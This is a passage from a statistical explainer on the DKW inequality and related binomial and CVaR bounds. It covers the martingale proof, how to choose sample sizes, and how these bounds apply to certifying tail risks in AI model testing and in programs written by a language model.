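Nobody would publish a bound with a 60% chance of being false, so the restriction never affected testers directly. It did affect proofs that use the inequality at all margins, including very small ones. *Robust Lottery Compression for Metric Voting* (2026), on voting rules that involve chance, integrates the one-sided bound over all ε > 0 and finds that the largest flattering gap averages at most √(π/(8n)), which is 0.0063 with 10,000 cases. *Confidence envelopes for the false discoveries with heterogeneous data* (2026) covers independent cases that do not all follow the same distribution, and compares F̂ with the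 average of their distribution functions. Its bound is e × exp(−2nε²), where e is about 2.72. Before Reeve's result, the same proof would have given a bound twice as large.

### Why no smaller constant works

Kolmogorov showed in 1933 that for a continuous loss the probability of a two-sided gap larger than x/√n tends to

2 exp(−2x²) − 2 exp(−8x²) + 2 exp(−18x²) − …

as n grows. The terms after the leading one vanish quickly as x increases. Any constant C below 2 would therefore fail for a large enough x once n was large enough, as Dudley notes. At the margin for δ = 0.05, the later terms lower the probability by less than one part in 10,000. For the one-sided gap the limit is exactly exp(−2x²), so no constant below 1 works at any x.

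The inequality is also close to exact for moderate n. The one-sided probability is below exp(−2nε²) by a fraction of roughly 2ε/3, according to a formula of Smirnov's that Dudley quotes. With 738 cases and a margin of 0.05, the DKW inequality overstates the chance of failure by about 3%, provided the loss is continuous.

Suppose two models have the same continuous loss distribution and we observe n losses from each. The natural analogue of the two-sided inequality would be that their observed curves differ by more than ε somewhere with probability at most 2 exp(−nε²). The exponent is halved because both curves are now noisy. Wei and Dudley (2011), in *Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz Inequalities for the Two-sample Case*, proved that this bound holds if and only if n is at least 458. For smaller samples the constant has to be larger than 2, and e is large enough for every n. With 1,476 cases per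 model, which is twice 738, two models with the same loss distribution will show a gap above 0.05 in at most 5% of comparisons.

### Why the shape of F does not matter

The inequality contains no term that depends on F, so a tester can apply it without knowing F. It needs no such term because every loss distribution is a stretched or squeezed version of the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. MIT's *Empirical Distribution Functions, Kolmogorov–Smirnov Tests, and the Mann–Whitney–Wilcoxon Test* (2012) sets out the argument.

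Let U be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the loss L be the U-quantile of F. Then L ≤ t exactly when U ≤ F(t). Since U is uniform, this happens with probability F(t), so L has the distribution function F. Therefore n i.i.d. losses drawn from F have the same joint distribution as the losses obtained by converting n independent uniform numbers in this way.

The conversion also preserves counts, so the share of losses at or below t equals the share of uniform numbers at or below F(t). The gap at threshold t therefore equals the gap for the uniform numbers at u = F(t). If F is continuous, u takes every value between 0 and 1 as t varies, so the largest gap for the losses equals the largest gap for the uniform numbers. This holds for any continuous F. Stretching the loss scale changes where the largest gap occurs but not its size.

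If the loss takes only a few values, F jumps, and u skips the values in between. The largest gap over a subset of points cannot exceed the largest gap over all of them, so the inequality still holds, and the true probability can be far below the bound. In the invented five-score model from earlier, F takes only the values 0.9, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.995 before it reaches 1. With 738 cases, the inequality bounds the chance of a two-sided gap above 0.05 at 5%, but the actual chance for this model is below one in 50,000, because the observed share very rarely differs from F by that much at any of these four points.

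### The proof

By the argument above, we only need to prove the inequality for continuous losses. The steps below follow Reeve's proof, which tracks a random process as the threshold moves along the scale, applies a theorem about fair games by Joseph Doob, and then chooses the best value of a free parameter λ.

Suppose the threshold starts above every possible loss and gradually falls. Let v be the true tail probability at the current threshold, so v rises from 0 to 1 as the threshold falls. Let N(v) be how many of the n test cases have losses above the threshold. Each case appears when the threshold passes its loss, and the values of v at which the cases appear are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The tester's bound is false if, for some v, the observed tail share N(v)/n is more than ε below v.

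Now imagine a gambler who bets, as the threshold falls, that too few cases will appear. The gambler's fortune is

M(v) = c^N(v) × ((1 − cv)/(1 − v))^(n − N(v)), with c = exp(−λ).

The parameter λ > 0 sets how aggressive the bets are, so c < 1. The fortune starts at 1, grows while no cases appear, and drops whenever one does.

These bets are fair. To see this, suppose the threshold has reached v, and take one case that has not yet appeared. It contributes a factor (1 − cv)/(1 − v) to the fortune. The case is equally likely to be anywhere in the remaining stretch of length 1 − v, so it appears before v + h with probability h/(1 − v), and its factor then becomes c. Otherwise its factor becomes (1 − c(v + h))/(1 − v − h). The expected factor at v + h is

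[h × c + (1 − v − h) × (1 − cv − ch)/(1 − v − h)] / (1 − v) = (1 − cv)/(1 − v),

which is the factor the case has now. The cases are independent, so the expected value of the product of all the factors does not change either. Whatever has happened so far, the gambler's expected future fortune equals the present one. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

By Doob's maximal inequality, a martingale that starts at 1 and never becomes negative has a probability of at most 1/a of ever reaching the level a. If the martingale is a gambler's fortune in a fair game, the expected fortune remains 1 even when the gambler stops on reaching a. The expected fortune is also at least p × a, where p is the probability of reaching a, so p is at most 1/a. For example, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever holding 20 times the starting stake.

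The next step connects the fortune to the tester's bound. The shortfall v − N(v)/n rises continuously between appearances and drops by 1/n at each one. It cannot jump upwards, so before it exceeds ε it must equal ε at some v between ε and 1. At that moment N(v) = n(v − ε). Substituting this into M(v) shows that the fortune is exp(n × g(v)), where

g(v) = −λ(v − ε) + (1 − v + ε) ln((1 − cv)/(1 − v)).

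Suppose there is a λ for which g(v) is at least 2ε² at every v. Then the tester's bound can be false only if the gambler's fortune reaches exp(2nε²) at some point. By Doob's inequality, this happens with probability at most exp(−2nε²), which is the one-sided DKW inequality.

### Choosing λ

It remains to find such a λ. If the gambler knew in advance the v at which the shortfall would reach ε, the best choice would be c = (v − ε)/v, and g(v) would then equal

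K(v) = (v − ε) ln((v − ε)/v) + (1 − v + ε) ln((1 − v + ε)/(1 − v)).

This K(v) is at least 2ε² for every v, which is the same fact that gives Hoeffding's inequality at a single threshold. But the gambler has to fix λ before the threshold starts to move, and a λ chosen for one value of v may do badly at another. The table shows g(v) for ε = 0.1, where the target is 0.02:

| v | g(v) if λ is best for v = 0.9 | g(v) if λ is best for v = 0.533 |
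|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0123 | 0.0206 |
| 0.3 | 0.0137 | 0.0203 |
| 0.5 | 0.0161 | 0.0201 |
| 0.7 | 0.0215 | 0.0206 |
| 0.9 | 0.0444 | 0.0316 |

A gambler who chooses the best λ for v = 0.9 does very well there but misses the target at v = 0.5 and below. With 200 cases, this choice gives only an upper limit of 8.6% on the probability that the bound fails, while the true limit is 1.8%. The λ that is best for v = 0.533 meets the target at every v.

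The choice is like a game in which the gambler picks λ and an opponent, who sees λ, picks the v that makes g smallest. Moving first is usually a disadvantage, but minimax theorems give conditions under which it is not. Le Boudec, who replaces the continuous movement of the threshold with a finite number of steps, uses Sion's minimax theorem. The value v* at which K is smallest is the hardest case even for someone who knows v, and the gambler's best first move is to choose λ for v*. For ε = 0.1, v* is 0.533, and in general it lies between 1/2 and (1 + ε)/2.

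We can check this λ directly, without general theorems. The slope of g at v* is zero, because v* is the lowest point of K and λ is the best choice there. As v rises from ε to 1, g may be concave at first, and then it is convex. Differentiating g twice shows that v* lies in the convex part, because v* is more than 1/2. On that part, g is therefore smallest at v*, where it equals K(v*) and is at least 2ε².

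A downward-bending stretch of curve is lowest at one of its two ends. At the right end it joins the upward-bending part, where g is at least 2ε². At the left end v = ε, and the formula for g becomes

g(ε) = ln(1 + ε²/(v*(1 − ε))).

Because v* is less than (1 + ε)/2, this is more than ln((1 + ε²)/(1 − ε²)), which is more than 2ε². So g(v) is at least 2ε² everywhere, which completes the proof. The proof places no condition on n or δ, so it removes the restriction in Massart's theorem.

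The two-sided inequality follows by symmetry. Replacing each uniform number U with 1 − U gives another set of uniform numbers and swaps the flattering and unflattering gaps, so the two gaps have the same distribution. By the union bound, the chance that either gap exceeds ε is at most 2 exp(−2nε²).

### What covering every threshold costs

The one-sided DKW bound, exp(−2nε²), is the same as Hoeffding's bound for a single threshold, so a tester who planned to use Hoeffding's inequality can cover every threshold at once without a larger sample or a wider margin.

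This is consistent with the earlier finding that a pointwise margin fails somewhere on the scale far more often than at one threshold, because Hoeffding's margin is wider than one threshold requires. With δ = 0.05 it is 1.22/√n, while the normal approximation needs only 0.82/√n at the median. About 0.7% of large tests understate the tail probability by more than 1.22/√n at the median, and about 5% do so somewhere on the scale. Hoeffding's margin is therefore just wide enough to cover every threshold at once with a failure rate of at most 5%.

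Uniformity does cost something compared with bounds that take account of how much less the observed share varies in the tail than at the median. Dudley derives a single-threshold bound that reflects this. Applied to the tester's problem, it shows that the probability of observing a tail share at least ε below the true value S is at most

exp(−nε² / (2(S − ε/3)(1 − S + ε/3))).

The product (S − ε/3)(1 − S + ε/3) is never more than 1/4, and when it equals 1/4 the bound is Hoeffding's. In the tail it is much smaller. The table gives the shortfall that this bound allows with 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05, next to the one-sided DKW margin:

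| True tail probability S | Shortfall allowed at one threshold | DKW margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0122 | 0.0122 |
| 0.03 | 0.0041 | 0.0122 |
| 0.003 | 0.0012 | 0.0122 |

For a tester who fixes a single threshold beforehand, the DKW margin is three times as wide as necessary if 3% of losses exceed the threshold, and ten times as wide if 0.3% do. Much of the excess width comes from using the same margin at every threshold. Reeve's theorem includes a local version whose margin adapts to the threshold.

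## Computing the tail bound and choosing the sample size

Computing a bound on the whole tail from n scores takes a few lines of arithmetic. The tester has to make most of the decisions before seeing the scores, because the stated confidence holds only if nobody adjusts the loss, the cases or δ afterwards.

### The procedure

1. Fix the loss, the judge or rule that assigns it, and the exact version of the model.
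2. Fix what counts as a case and the distribution that will supply the cases.
3. Choose the failure probability δ.
4. Choose the number of cases n.
5. Draw n fresh cases independently from that distribution, run the model on each one and record its loss.
6. Sort the losses, which gives the observed tail share Ŝ(t) at every threshold t.
7. Compute ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) and report that S(t) ≤ Ŝ(t) + ε for every t.

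Results are hard to interpret when testers don't define what counts as a case. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a language model from 2023. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that for four prompts the model had given an answer more harmful than a fixed refusal. The exact 95% confidence interval for the share of prompts that produce such an answer is 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual answers, however, and the rate per answer is unknown because the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

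Fresh cases are ones that played no part in building, tuning or choosing the model. In *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026) used fresh cases to test programs that a language model had written for tasks such as packing virtual machines and routing traffic. Their loss was the cost of the new program minus the cost of the existing one on the same workload, so a positive loss meant the new program did worse. After the language model finished its search, they froze the program and ran it on about 28,000 new workloads. With δ = 0.01, that gives a margin of 0.0091. They then computed an upper bound on the average of the worst 5% of losses, and certified the program if the bound was below zero.

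They certified 24 of 35 programs, each with 99% confidence. A claim about all of them together would need a correction. They rightly called the other results inconclusive, because an upper bound above the limit does not show that a program breaks the limit. On the server placement problem, all five programs had a negative observed average, but only three were certified.

The bound applies only to the tested version of the model. If developers fix failures found in the test, they need to draw new cases to test the new version, because they used the old cases to change the model.

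### The bound for the invented test

In the invented test, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, so ε = √(2.996/20,000), or about 0.0122. This is half the margin from the grid argument. Adding ε to the observed shares of 3% above 0.5, 0.3% above 0.9 and 0 above 0.99 gives upper bounds of about 4.2%, 1.5% and 1.2%.

If the hospital from the earlier example asks about a threshold of 0.85 and the tester finds 42 losses above it, the bound is 0.0042 + 0.0122, or about 1.6%. From the i-th smallest loss up to the next one, the bound is (n − i)/n + ε, so the sorted list gives the bound at every threshold. Where the sum exceeds 1, the tester can use 1. With only the ten losses sorted earlier, ε is 0.39 and the bound on S(0.5) is 0.59, which is nearly useless.

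The bound stays at ε above the largest observed loss, so the 1.2% at 0.99 depends only on n and δ. This test would give the same figure for a model that could never score above 0.99.

When publishing, the tester should round the margin up, because 0.0122 is slightly below the exact value of 0.01224. The claim could read:

> We scored the model on 10,000 cases that we drew independently from [named source]. With 95% confidence, for every loss level t at once, the probability that a new case from this source has a loss above t is at most the share of our cases with a loss above t, plus 0.0123.

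For a single threshold, the tester can write that, with 95% confidence, at most 4.23% of cases from this source produce a loss above 0.5. Readers also need the number of cases with a loss above 0.5, which is 300, and the total number of cases to redo the calculation. Kaur reviewed nine public safety disclosures about leading AI models and found only one result reported with both exact numbers.

### Common misreadings

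The 95% in this claim describes the testing procedure, not this one result. Many readers will take it to mean that there is a 95% chance that S(0.5) is below 4.23%. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* lists this misreading among the common errors. To give a probability for this particular model, the tester would also need a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of S(0.5) was before the test.

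In the example, the natural estimate of the failure rate S(0.5) is the observed 3%, not the 4.23% bound. A model with no loss above 0.5 in 100 cases has a bound of 12.3%, nearly three times as high, but it may well be the safer model. Its bound is higher because the tester ran fewer cases.

For the same reason, a reader can't rank two models by comparing their bounds. Overlapping intervals don't show that two models are equally good either. In the guide's example, the 95% intervals 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84 overlap, but a direct test of the difference gives a P value of 0.03. Comparing models also takes more data than bounding one. By Kaur's calculation, an 80% chance of distinguishing a harm rate of 0.5% from one of 1% requires about 3,679 prompts per model. To bound a single model's rate at 1%, 299 prompts are enough if none of them produces harm.

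An interval also does not predict the result of the next test. According to the guide, if two studies of the same size measure the same quantity, the first study's 95% interval contains the second study's estimate only 83% of the time, because both estimates are noisy.

### How many cases to test

Solving the margin formula for n gives the number of cases for a chosen margin:

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

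| Margin ε | Cases at δ = 0.05 | Cases at δ = 0.01 | Cases at δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 150 | 231 | 346 |
| 0.05 | 600 | 922 | 1,382 |
| 0.01 | 14,979 | 23,026 | 34,539 |
| 0.001 | 1.5 million | 2.3 million | 3.5 million |
| 0.0001 | 150 million | 230 million | 345 million |

The required sample size n grows only logarithmically with 1/δ, so a large increase in confidence takes relatively few extra cases. Going from 95% to 99% confidence takes 54% more cases, and going from δ = 0.05 to δ = 0.000001 takes fewer than five times as many. With n fixed at 10,000, lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the margin ε from 0.0122 to 0.0186. Reducing the margin takes many more cases, because n is proportional to 1/ε². Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, and a margin ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many.

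To show that a tail probability is below some limit, a tester needs a margin smaller than that limit. Suppose the organisation accepts losses above 0.9 in at most 1% of cases. A DKW test with 10,000 cases can't certify this, because the margin alone is 1.22%, so the model would fail even if no test loss exceeded 0.9. Checking this beforehand avoids paying for a test that can't succeed. Karimi and colleagues made a comparable check before they let the language model search for new programs. For one of their eight problems, the existing program was provably optimal on 35.5% of workloads. Any replacement would have had a loss of at least zero on those workloads, so the average over its worst 5% could never be negative, and they dropped the problem.

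A model that meets the limit can still fail the test by chance, so the tester needs more cases than the margin alone requires. Suppose the limit at 0.5 is 5% and the true S(0.5) is 3%. A margin of 0.02 requires 3,745 cases, but then the model passes only if the observed share is 3% or less, which happens in about half of all tests. For a 90% chance of passing, the gap of 0.02 has to cover both the margin, 1.22/√n, and 1.28 standard deviations of the observed share, which add another 0.22/√n. This requires about 5,200 cases.

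Publicly available safety benchmarks are smaller than this. The eight that Kaur examined have between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Even if the prompts were independent draws, the DKW margin at δ = 0.05 would be 7.8% for the smallest and 2.7% for the largest. It would be 5.4% for AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests.

### The exact bound at one threshold

If the organisation fixed the threshold of 0.5 before the test, the tester can use the exact binomial bound, which Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson introduced in 1934. The upper bound is the rate p at which the observed count or a lower one would have probability δ. For 300 losses above 0.5 in 10,000 cases, p is 3.30%, meaning that a model with that rate would produce 300 or fewer such losses in 5% of tests. Statistical software computes p as the (1 − δ)-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, where k is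 the count.

By definition, the bound is below the true rate only if the observed count is so low that, at the true rate, a count that low or lower has probability less than δ. The bound is therefore below the true rate with probability less than δ.

| Threshold t | Losses above t | DKW bound, all thresholds | Binomial bound, this threshold only | Binomial bounds, these three thresholds jointly |
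|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 300 | 4.23% | 3.30% | 3.39% |
| 0.9 | 30 | 1.53% | 0.41% | 0.44% |
| 0.99 | 0 | 1.23% | 0.030% | 0.041% |

The last column splits δ equally among the three thresholds. At 0.99, the DKW bound is 41 times the binomial bound for that threshold alone.

The simpler normal approximation is unreliable for rare events. If no sampled loss exceeds the threshold, the estimated standard deviation is 0, so the approximate upper bound is also 0. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies control policies whose inner workings the tester can't see, uses Clopper–Pearson for a similar reason. It draws a new starting state and new random disturbances for every test run, so the outcomes are independent, as the bound requires.

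The confidence of an exact bound never falls below the stated level. Some regulators therefore require exact methods, according to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013), although these methods give wider intervals than approximate ones. The extra width arises partly because counts are whole numbers, which usually makes the actual confidence somewhat higher than the stated level.

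### The rule of three

When no loss exceeds the threshold, the exact bound is 1 − δ^(1/n). If the true rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the bound is the value of p that makes this equal to δ. Since ln(1 − p) is never more than −p, the bound is at most ln(1/δ)/n. For δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is 2.996, so the bound is just under 3/n. For δ = 0.01, it is about 4.6/n.

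Doctors know this as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it for n above 30 to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations without a death. For smaller n the rule is still valid but slightly too cautious. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) used the exact formula to check how often a procedure for evaluating AI reports a stable signal where none exists. The procedure reported no such signal in 20 components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on its false positive rate, compared with 15% from the rule of three. The bound was below the 20% tolerance fixed beforehand, so the procedure passed. The paper limits the claim to components sampled in the same way and says the result does not show that the procedure has no false positives.

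Drug regulators require the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, and analysts can apply it to subgroups such as one age band. A model tester might apply it to prompts in Spanish. If 500 of 10,000 clean cases were in Spanish, the bound for Spanish prompts is 3/500, or 0.6%, rather than the 0.03% for all 10,000 cases. The same review warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more frequent than it is if people mistake the bound for an estimate.

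To certify a rate of ε at one threshold, the tester needs about ln(1/δ)/ε cases without a failure. The DKW inequality needs about ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) cases, which is 1/(2ε) times as many. Kaur gives the single-threshold number as 299 for a rate of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. For the same rates, DKW needs about 15,000, 1.5 million and 150 million cases, and it certifies them only at thresholds that no observed loss exceeded. If running and scoring a case costs one cent, certifying 0.1% costs about $30 at one threshold and $15,000 with DKW.

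If a model produces no harmful outputs on AdvBench's 520 prompts, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or one in 174, on the rate of harmful outputs. Kaur argues that a laboratory with this result should publish the bound and not just the zero count.

A model is unlikely to finish the test without a failure unless its true failure rate is much lower than the limit. With a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit of 0.1%, it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 cases without a failure. For a 90% chance, its true rate has to be about one in 28,000. The tester can allow for one failure by planning a test of 4,742 cases, which also certifies 0.1% if only one case fails.

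But the tester has to choose between these plans before testing. Suppose someone tests 2,995 cases, sees one failure, and then runs another 1,747, hoping to end with one failure in 4,742. A model with a true failure rate of exactly 0.1% then has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

### Which bound to pay for

The binomial bound is the better choice when the threshold is fixed before the test and no other threshold will be needed, as when a company rule counts answers scoring 0.75 or higher as harmful. With the 5% limit and 3% true rate used above, the binomial bound needs about 900 cases for a 90% chance of passing, compared with 5,200 for DKW.

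If several thresholds matter and the tester can list them in advance, binomial bounds with δ divided among them are still much lower than the DKW bound in the tail. Even with 100 thresholds, one that no loss exceeded gets a bound of 0.076% in the 10,000-case test, compared with 1.23% from DKW. These bounds also cover the levels between listed thresholds. Because S(t) never increases as t rises, a bound on S(0.5) also holds for S(0.7), though it may be loose.

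The comparison reverses near the median, where a list of about seven thresholds already makes each binomial bound as wide as the DKW bound, and a longer list makes it wider. DKW is worth using there, and also when nobody can say in advance which loss levels will matter, for example because the losses are in dollars and have no natural cut-offs. It also helps when the tester will compute several other figures from the same data because, as *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* points out, the tester need not split δ among them. For rare losses at unplanned thresholds, a band that narrows in the tail gives a tighter bound than DKW's constant margin.

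A tester can also get both kinds of bound from one set of cases. In the 10,000-case test, the tester could use δ = 0.04 for a binomial bound at the most important threshold, say 0.99, and δ = 0.01 for a DKW bound at all other thresholds. By the union bound, all the claims hold together with 95% confidence. The bound at 0.99 rises from 0.030% to 0.033%, and the DKW margin from 1.23% to 1.52%.

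## From tail probabilities to quantiles, averages and worst-case averages

Instead of a tail probability, an organisation may limit the loss level that 95% of cases stay within, the average loss, or the average over the worst 5% of cases. A tester who has a DKW bound on S(t) can bound all three from the same sorted losses, with 95% confidence that the three bounds hold at once.

### One curve for every figure

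By the DKW inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, F(t) is at least G(t) = max(F̂(t) − ε, 0) at every threshold t. If M is the largest possible loss, we can set G(t) = 1 for t ≥ M, because F(t) = 1 there.

Snell and colleagues use this to bound quantiles. Let q be the p-quantile of G, the smallest loss level at which G reaches p. Then F(q) ≥ G(q) ≥ p, so F reaches p at or below q, and its p-quantile is at most q.

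Many risk figures are weighted averages of quantiles, ∫ w(p) F⁻¹(p) dp, where F⁻¹(p) is the p-quantile and the weights w(p) are never negative and integrate to 1:

| Figure | Weights |
|---|---|
| Mean loss | 1 at every p between 0 and 1 |
| β-quantile | All the weight at p = β |
| CVaR at level β | 1/(1 − β) for p above β, 0 below |

Every quantile of F is at most the same quantile of G, so any weighted average of F's quantiles is at most the same weighted average of G's. All these bounds hold whenever F stays at or above G, so the tester need not split δ among them.

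A bound on a single figure is often more likely to hold than the band it comes from, because F can fall below G at some loss levels without making the bound on a particular average false. Snell and colleagues saw this in 1,000 trials on an image-classification task, each with 500 cases and δ = 0.05. The band from the exact counterpart of the DKW inequality was false somewhere in 3.1% of trials, but the resulting bound on the average of the 0.6- to 0.9-quantiles was never false.

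G is also the distribution function of an altered test. In the invented test of 10,000 cases, where ε is 0.0122 and M is 1, the altered test replaces the smallest 1.22% of the losses, about 122 of them, with losses equal to 1. The mean, quantiles and CVaR of the altered losses are the upper bounds on the true values. Liang and Luo (2023) prove in *A Distribution Optimization Framework for Confidence Bounds of Risk Measures* that no distribution inside the band gives a higher value than G, for any risk measure that never falls when losses get worse. A tester who knows only the band and M therefore cannot justify a smaller upper bound.

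The variance can fall when losses get worse. For example, if 99% of cases have a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0, raising the rest to 1 reduces the variance to 0. The tester needs both sides of the band to bound the variance or the share of losses between 0.5 and 0.9.

### Quantiles

The upper bound on the β-quantile is the k-th smallest loss, where k = ⌈n(β + ε)⌉ is n(β + ε) rounded up to a whole number. At least k of the n losses are at or below this loss, so F̂ is at least β + ε there. If the band holds, F is therefore at least β there.

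For the 95% quantile in the invented test, k = ⌈10,000 × 0.96224⌉ = 9,623. The 9,623rd smallest loss is at most 0.5, because 9,700 of the losses are. The tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of new cases will have a loss of at most 0.5. For the 98% quantile, k = 9,923, and the 9,923rd smallest loss is at most 0.9.

The rank cannot exceed n, so with 10,000 cases the method works only for quantiles up to about the 98.8% level. If the organisation cares about only one quantile and fixes its level beforehand, the tester can do better with the binomial distribution. The number of losses at or below the true 99% quantile is at least 9,900 on average, and the binomial distribution gives the chance that it is unusually high or low. The tester can then bound the 95% quantile above by about the 9,537th smallest loss and the 99% quantile by about the 9,917th.

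On a coarse scale, a quantile bound can stay one step too high no matter how many cases the tester adds. In the five-score model from the first section, exactly 95% of losses are at or below 0.25, so the 95% quantile is 0.25. The DKW bound is 0.25 or lower only if the observed share of losses at or below 0.25 is at least 0.95 + ε, which happens in at most 5% of tests, whatever their size. In all other tests, the bound is 0.5 or higher. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* identifies this as a property of quantiles, which can jump when the distribution changes only slightly.

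### The mean

The mean of a loss between 0 and M is the area under its tail curve. Raising the observed curve by ε, up to a maximum of 1, adds at most εM to that area. If the 10,000 invented losses average 0.08, the true mean is at most 0.0923.

Hoeffding's inequality also adds εM to the mean, with the same ε, but it doesn't cap tail probabilities at 1, so the DKW bound is never higher. If every test loss were 0.5, the DKW bound would add 0.0061 to the mean, the effect of moving 1.22% of the losses to 1, while Hoeffding's inequality would add 0.0122.

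It also needs only an upper limit on the loss, whereas Hoeffding's margin grows with the distance between the smallest and largest possible losses. This matters when the loss is a difference between two costs, which may be very negative in some cases.

### The average over the worst cases

CVaR at level β is the average loss over the worst fraction 1 − β of cases. When many cases have the same loss, the worst fraction may include only some of them. In the five-score model, the worst 1% consists of the 0.5% of cases with a loss of 1 and a third of the 1.5% with a loss of 0.75. CVaR at level 0.99 is therefore (0.005 × 1 + 0.005 × 0.75)/0.01 = 0.875.

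To bound CVaR, average the quantiles of G from level β to level 1. For p up to 1 − ε, the p-quantile of G is the observed quantile at level p + ε. These levels together contribute the observed quantiles from β + ε to 1, whose total is (1 − β − ε) times the observed CVaR at level β + ε. For p above 1 − ε, the quantile of G is M, which contributes ε × M. Dividing by 1 − β gives

CVaR at level β ≤ [(1 − β − ε) × (observed CVaR at level β + ε) + ε × M] / (1 − β).

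Thomas and Learned-Miller published an equivalent bound in 2019, as a sum over the gaps between sorted losses. Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, rewrote it as a weighted average of M, with weight ε/(1 − β), and the average over a smaller, more extreme part of the observed tail. This form is easier to interpret.

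Suppose the worst 500 of the 10,000 invented losses average 0.59, and the worst 378 average 0.64. For β = 0.95, M = 1 has a weight of 0.245, so the bound is 0.755 × 0.64 + 0.245 × 1, or about 0.73. A simpler method adds ε/(1 − β) times the range of the loss to the observed average of 0.59, which gives 0.83. Liang and Luo show that the margin this method adds is 20 times as wide as necessary for the worst 5% of a uniformly distributed loss.

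The weight of M depends on the number of cases and on how extreme the tail is. At δ = 0.05 it is:

| Cases n | Mean | Worst 10% | Worst 5% | Worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.9% | 38.7% | 77.4% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 1.2% | 12.2% | 24.5% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 0.4% | 3.9% | 7.7% | 38.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 12.2% |

Once ε reaches 1 − β, losses equal to M fill the whole of the worst fraction in the altered test, so M takes all the weight and the bound is M, which the tester knew before testing. The bound starts to fall below M at about 600 cases for β = 0.95 and 14,979 for β = 0.99. To reduce M's weight to 10%, the tester needs about 60,000 cases for the worst 5% and 1.5 million for the worst 1%.

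A smaller upper bound may still be possible where the DKW bound equals M. Pariente and Indelman quote a result by Brown (2007) for continuous losses, whose margin is the range of the loss times √(5 ln(3/δ)/((1 − β)n)). For the worst 5% in the invented test, it gives 0.79, compared with 0.73 from the DKW bound. For the worst 1%, it adds 0.45 to the observed average, so with 10,000 cases it can be below M, while the DKW bound cannot. Berk–Jones bands also reduce the problem because they narrow in the tail.

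The band also gives a lower bound on CVaR, which a tester can use to show that a model breaks a limit. The tester discards the worst fraction ε of the observed losses and averages the next-worst fraction 1 − β. For β = 0.95 in the invented test, the bound is the average of the observed quantiles between about 0.938 and 0.988. If the upper and lower bounds must hold together with 95% confidence, the tester needs the two-sided margin.

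### Why the largest possible loss matters

Any upper bound on a mean or a CVaR must depend on M unless we make some other assumption about the tail. Consider a model that costs nothing on 99,999 cases in 100,000 and K dollars on the remaining one. A test of 10,000 cases will usually miss the costly case and record only zeros, whatever K is. The true mean is K/100,000, and the average over the worst 5% of cases is K/5,000. Both grow without limit as K increases, so no number calculated from the zeros alone can bound them.

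The DKW bound on S(t) and the bounds on quantiles still hold in this example, because they limit how often a large loss occurs, not how large it is. Lower bounds on the mean also hold. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, conclude that no valid interval of a chosen width exists for the mean when the distribution's shape is unknown and its values have no limit. For some of these cases, they use DKW to compute a lower bound that approaches the true mean as the number of runs grows.

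A tester can replace M with an assumption about how quickly the tail thins out. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) derives bounds on CVaR for losses whose tails thin out at least as fast as an exponential curve. The bounds depend on constants describing the tail, which the tester has to know in advance. For a new AI system, such an assumption is usually harder to defend than a value of M, because it concerns the losses that the test is least likely to contain.

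For scores between 0 and 1, the upper limit M on the loss is 1. For a loss in dollars, a limit on what the system can spend may provide M. The tester can also count every loss above, say, $1 million as $1 million, provided the published claim is about the capped loss. Setting M too high only loosens the bound, but setting it too low makes the guarantee invalid.

### Certifying programs that a language model wrote

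Karimi and colleagues used this CVaR bound for the certificates described earlier, on programs that a language model wrote to replace existing ones. Their loss is the new program's cost minus the old one's, so a negative CVaR at level 0.95 means the new program has a lower cost on average even over the worst 5% of differences. Their method, TAILOR, also uses CVaR to guide the search.

If the CVaR of the cost difference (new program minus old) is negative, the new program is better in two ways. Its average cost is lower, because the average difference over the worst 5% of workloads is at least the overall average difference. The CVaR of its optimality gap is also lower. A program's optimality gap is its cost minus the lowest possible cost for the same workload, so the new gap equals the old gap plus the difference. Over the workloads where the new gap is worst, the old gap and the difference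 each average at most their own CVaR. The new gap's CVaR is therefore at most the sum of the two, which is less than the old gap's CVaR because the difference's CVaR is negative. This argument doesn't require calculating the lowest possible cost, which is often impractical.

This argument fails for quantiles. If two independent faults each occur in 4% of cases and each causes a loss of 1, the loss from each fault has a 95% quantile of 0. At least one of them occurs in 7.8% of cases, so their total loss has a 95% quantile of 1.

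The choice of target also changed the programs. In one problem, a program decides which requests to admit to a batch on a graphics processor, and the old rule was first come, first served. Programs that the language model optimised for the average difference improved the mean by 29.8%, but they did worse than the old rule on 7.5% of request streams and lost 9.2% on average over the worst 5% of differences. Programs optimised for CVaR improved the mean by 12.3% and gained 6.0% on average over their worst 5%.

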